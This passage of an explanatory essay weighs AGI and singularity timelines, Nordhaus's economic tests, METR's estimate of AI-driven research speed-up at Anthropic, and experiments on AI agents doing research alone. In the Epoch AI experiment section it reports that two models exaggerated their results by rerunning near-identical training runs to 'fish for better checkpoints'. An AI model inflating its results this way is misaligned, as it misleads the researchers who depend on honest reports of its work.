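| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In the scenario's forecast, 2027 was only the most likely single year, and the medians were later. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. Several newspapers reported the change in late 2025 as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. Comparing the old most likely year with the new median made the delay look longer than it was. Even so, both men had moved their medians back since April 2025, by several years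 or, in Kokotajlo's case, nearly that much.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that events had moved at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction gave 84%. The choice of average therefore changed the result as much as lenient marking changes Kurzweil's score. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By October 2026 Todd was citing a pace of 70–90%.

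In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. They revised their forecasts again three months later, after the evaluation group METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. His version of their model had also put the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's estimate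 by November below 4%.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Hassabis had spoken of four years or sooner, but by October he was talking of two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. As a demanding test, he has suggested seeing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

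Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, has hardly changed his forecast. In 2011 he gave human-level AI an even chance by 2028. Digg reported that in November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. If it arrives on time, his forecast will be one of the best long-range forecasts about AI on record, though it would still be a single success picked out afterwards from many forecasts.

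Not everyone thinks the shift was justified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence that year as the default. He also thinks many of them were catching up on earlier evidence they had missed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster AI research is weak evidence that machines will soon excel at everything else. Someone who expected a lack of data from other fields to stop progress short of that has no reason to change their mind.

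### How precise can such dates be?

Between April 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two and a half years later and then one and a half years earlier, and in November it moved earlier again. Forecasters deserve more trust if they learned from 2026, but if new evidence can shift a median by two years within months, a date quoted to the nearest year looks more precise than it is.

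Such swings are hard to avoid, because small changes in the inputs have large effects. In April 2026 Kokotajlo changed two assumptions about AI that could replace a company's programmers. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and he reduced this to one year. He also cut his estimate of how long the length of such tasks takes to double from 5.5 months to four. Suppose that AI starts from tasks of three hours, that a working year has 2,000 hours, and that the doubling time stays constant. The old assumptions require 11 doublings and give a wait of five years. The new ones require a little over nine and give about three. (Kokotajlo's own model is more complicated and lets the pace change.)

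The methods in the November update use much the same data, yet their forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, which is further evidence of the uncertainty. That range doesn't account for any mistake the methods share, just as the narrow margin on the 1960 population forecast didn't account for the chance that its equation was wrong.

Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 for two decades, but that doesn't make them precise. He did so by extending the same curves, and many of his shorter-term forecasts from those curves failed.

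Several forecasts will soon reach their dates, which will give forecasters better feedback than they have had before. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research expects this to be clearly falsified by the middle of that year and complains that nobody knows what probability Anthropic attached to it. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for AGI by 2027 in a widely read 2024 essay. A scorecard of that essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to judge. Legg's date comes at the end of 2027, Clark's at the end of 2028, Kurzweil's first in 2029 and Vinge's in 2030.

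## What can be measured before the date arrives

People can start checking a singularity forecast before its date arrives, whether that date is 2030 or 2045. If a feedback loop is going to transform the world by then, economists may be able to see it in statistics on income and investment, and AI developers should see it in the pace of their own research.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017; journal version, 2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in American data. He defined an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. The American economy has not grown that fast in any year since official records began in 1929. Even in 1942, war production raised output by only about 19%.

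The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet the economy grew at an ordinary pace. Nordhaus argues this is because production also needs labour, energy and materials. If a bakery spends 2% of its costs on computing and can't use computers to replace anything else, free computing saves it 2% at most. But if machines can replace the bakers and drivers too, the bakery will spend a growing share of its money on computing, even as computing gets cheaper. Computing is itself a product, so a growing economy makes more of it, which raises growth again.

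The outcome therefore depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else. Growth accelerates if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering to growth. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, a σ of 1.25, and technology that makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth rose slowly at first and exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes.

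In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. The wait depends enormously on σ. To raise capital's share from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's has to rise sixfold, and in this kind of model that takes

6^(σ/(σ − 1))

times as much capital per worker, counting improvements in quality. With σ at 1.25 the figure is about 7,800. With σ at 2 it is only 36, and with σ at 1.1 it is more than 360 million.

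Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and the data can't show on which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
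| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden progress in computing is raising productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

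He then extended the two positive trends in a straight line. Capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would need more than a century to become that dominant. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that technology makes cheaper. Among 89 categories of spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

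Nordhaus's tests describe the economy up to 2015 well, but the date of 2100 is much weaker because it comes from extending a trend in a straight line, and the hypothesis he was testing is that the trend will bend. The first test is the most important, and its result was ambiguous. Nordhaus could not distinguish a σ of 1.1, which allows a singularity in his model, from a σ of 0.9, which rules it out.

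### Where those indicators stand

American output grew by between 2% and 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, far below the 20% threshold. Output per hour worked grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about 1.5% a year in the decade before the pandemic. That is a mild acceleration of the kind Nordhaus was looking for, but productivity growth also rose during the internet boom, to about 3% a year, and fell back after 2004.

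Capital's share of income has risen further. In late 2025 American workers received about 54% of the income of non-farm businesses, the lowest share since records began in 1947, leaving roughly 46% for capital. At Nordhaus's trend of 0.47 points a year, capital would reach 80% in the late 2090s, almost exactly when he expected. To reach 80% by 2045, Kurzweil's date, it would have to gain 1.7 points a year.

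Information capital has probably grown quickly too, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This indicator is a poor test at the moment because it rises as soon as a company buys chips, whether or not they ever produce anything worth the price.

Wages are no better as a warning sign, because they could rise or fall as a singularity begins. In Nordhaus's main simulation, workers end up with a vanishing share of income, yet by year 80 their wages are rising by 200% a year because total income has grown so much. If he assumes instead that machines can fully replace unskilled workers, unskilled wages fall along with the price of machines.

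All these figures may also lag far behind the technology. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. AI could also be improving very quickly while it is still too small a part of the economy to noticeably raise growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annual revenue of somewhat more than $100 billion, about 0.1% of world output. If their revenue doubled every year and all of it were additional output, it would add 0.1 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 1.6 points in the fifth, and more than 20 points only in the ninth. Ordinary growth figures in 2026 are therefore good evidence against a singularity that has already transformed the economy, but weak evidence about one predicted for the 2030s.

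### A measurement inside an AI company

Good's loop should show up much earlier in AI research than in national accounts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen of the company's employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

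The published evidence is mainly an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR considers 1.3 to 3 a plausible range for the true speed-up. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

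METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers have to take the cause of the speed-up largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said, believably, that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

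Readers disagree even about what the published index shows. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, with the same pace of progress before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits quite well.

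The difference will matter more each year. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. Here are three histories that all produce the same 29 points in the first year:

| What happened | Points after one year | Points after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old pace | 29 | 44 |
| A steady pace twice as fast as before | 29 | 58 |
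| A pace that doubles again in the second year | 29 | 87 |

Only the last is an explosion in Good's sense. By late 2027 the three should be easy to tell apart if researchers can still measure progress, but METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

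### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubled progress implies a much larger boost to the people doing the research.

Progress in AI comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. If each normally supplies half and training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments is unchanged, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the pace of research. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. She raises it to about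 ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost.

The agreement with the staff's figure is less impressive than it looks. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools than without them. Cotra's squaring step also depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists have not been able to measure.

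Her reasoning, applied in reverse, can test the claim that scarce chips will prevent an intelligence explosion. In one version of Forethought's formula for research output, adding any number of researchers could at most double the pace of research. If AI is making software improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast, that version is already wrong. It could still be right if METR's lowest plausible figure of 1.3 is correct, because software would then be improving at most 1.6 times as fast.

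Anthropic had set itself a threshold for accelerated progress, which it meets if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on a forecast of what future models would do rather than on observed progress, which outsiders could in principle check.

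### AI researchers working alone

Two experiments in 2026 asked whether AI agents could do AI research without people, and in both the agents failed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent something as useful as a recent human discovery, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the paper on that technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It cut them off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a technique that would beat a strong existing method.

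Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal running times it achieved 15%, apparently by adapting older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5's notes describe some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary at random, the best of ten identical runs will typically score about one and a half standard deviations above the average, so a useless method can appear to work.

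Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, but still fell short of the original. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. However, the models were compared with a method already known to have succeeded, which most human teams with the same instructions and budget would probably also fail to match.

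*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished papers, so that no agent could know the answers, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to write their own papers on them. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

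*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on more than a hundred hours spent reading the agents' logs. It reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else, and they finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

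Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The team also admits that it is known for sceptical views about self-improvement, which is one reason it recruited co-authors who disagreed. But the verdict is hard to blame on prejudice, because the logs record an agent stopping early with most of its money left, a mistake any reviewer could see.

### How all of these results can be true

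METR measured what a company achieves when its researchers use AI, while the two experiments measured what AI achieves without human researchers. Suppose a researcher spends 90% of the week writing code, running tests and analysing results, and the other 10% choosing what to try and when to give up. If AI makes the first kind of work 100 times faster and doesn't help with the second, the week's work takes 0.1 + 0.9/100, or about 11%, of the original time. The researcher is about nine times as productive, close to Cotra's estimate. But an agent working alone may produce nothing worth publishing, because it is bad at choosing what to try and when to give up.

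The tasks also differ. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which developers can train models to do by rewarding correct answers. The agents in the two experiments failed mainly at recognising promising directions and at assessing bad ones honestly, and few training exercises have correct answers for either skill. METR's data also include models that Anthropic had not released, while outside researchers could use only commercially available ones.

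The same gap may explain much of why AI has had little visible effect on the economic figures. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the best models met 65% of the standards on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that no model tested met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. An employer who has to check and repair a third of the work will usually keep the employee.

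If AI never learns to make the choices that fill the last 10% of the researcher's week, Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies, and research labour cannot become more than ten times as productive. Cotra's estimate would already be close to that maximum, and a naive extrapolation from it to superintelligence within a year would fail. If AI does learn to make those choices, the limit disappears. The Epoch AI and Kirgis experiments are therefore more direct evidence of whether there will be an explosion than the size of the speed-up is.

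### When faster progress is a runaway

Progress can speed up without being self-reinforcing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted straight lines and hyperbolas to four measures of AI ability and compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed an acceleration, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that technique, and the speedup from a single technique can be temporary.

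A sudden supply of AI labour would also speed up research at first even if diminishing returns were strong enough to prevent an explosion. With the supply of chips held fixed, each doubling of software efficiency would take about a quarter less time than the last under the optimistic estimates for the research equation, and about an eighth more under the estimate from computer chess. An interval as wide as METR's is too wide to show this difference after one doubling. After four doublings, which would take between one and two years if the first took 4.5 months, the pace would have tripled under the optimistic estimates and fallen by more than a third under the chess estimate.

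Developers could find out sooner by running controlled experiments, as Ho and Whitfill recommend. A company could give AI assistance to only one of two teams with the same chips, or repeat old projects with half the computing power. Most of the necessary data belongs to companies that have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

No amount of such data would show that growth will continue without limit. On a simple S-curve, the growth rate has fallen by 10% by the time a quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling. If researchers measure the rate to within 10% and see no slowdown, they have learned only that the ceiling is at least about ten times the present level. That would still be useful to know, since a tenfold improvement could matter a great deal.

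### Readings that would separate the three answers

For forecasts that put superhuman AI around 2030 and great economic change by 2045, these measurements would help most over the next few years:

| Measurement | Favours "on time" | Favours "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Time for software efficiency to double on a fixed supply of chips | Shorter with each doubling | The same or longer |
| Open-ended research by AI alone | Expert reviewers accept most of the papers in a larger repeat of the Kirgis study | Reviewers keep rejecting them while scores on well-specified tasks rise |
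| Inventing a training technique | A model matches a human discovery it has never seen | Models succeed only when they know the answer |
| Generation time | Falls from months to weeks | Stays at several months |
| Capital's share of American income | Rises by 1.7 points a year or more | Keeps rising by half a point a year or less |
| American economic growth | Passes 5% a year by the early 2030s | Stays at 2–3% |

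The 5% figure assumes that the growth rate doubles at regular intervals. To go from 2.5% to 20% by 2045, it has to double three times, the first time before 2032. Growth could also stay flat for longer and then rise very suddenly, so the last two rows are weaker evidence than the first three. The rows can also give different results. If research accelerates for years while the economy doesn't, forecasts of an intelligence explosion may prove right even if it doesn't transform daily life by 2045, as some expected.

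The evidence in the "late" column doesn't support "impossible", because a slow approach and a permanent barrier can look the same for decades. To support a claim of impossibility, researchers would have to find a failure that extra resources don't reduce. Suppose they increased computing power a thousandfold, tried new kinds of chip and new learning methods, and found that every machine still failed just as often at something most people do easily. Penrose's theory might explain that result, but a shortage of money or training data would not, because either shortage would ease as the supply grew. The failures of 2026 fall far short of such a result because they involve only a handful of models on three research problems within a few months.
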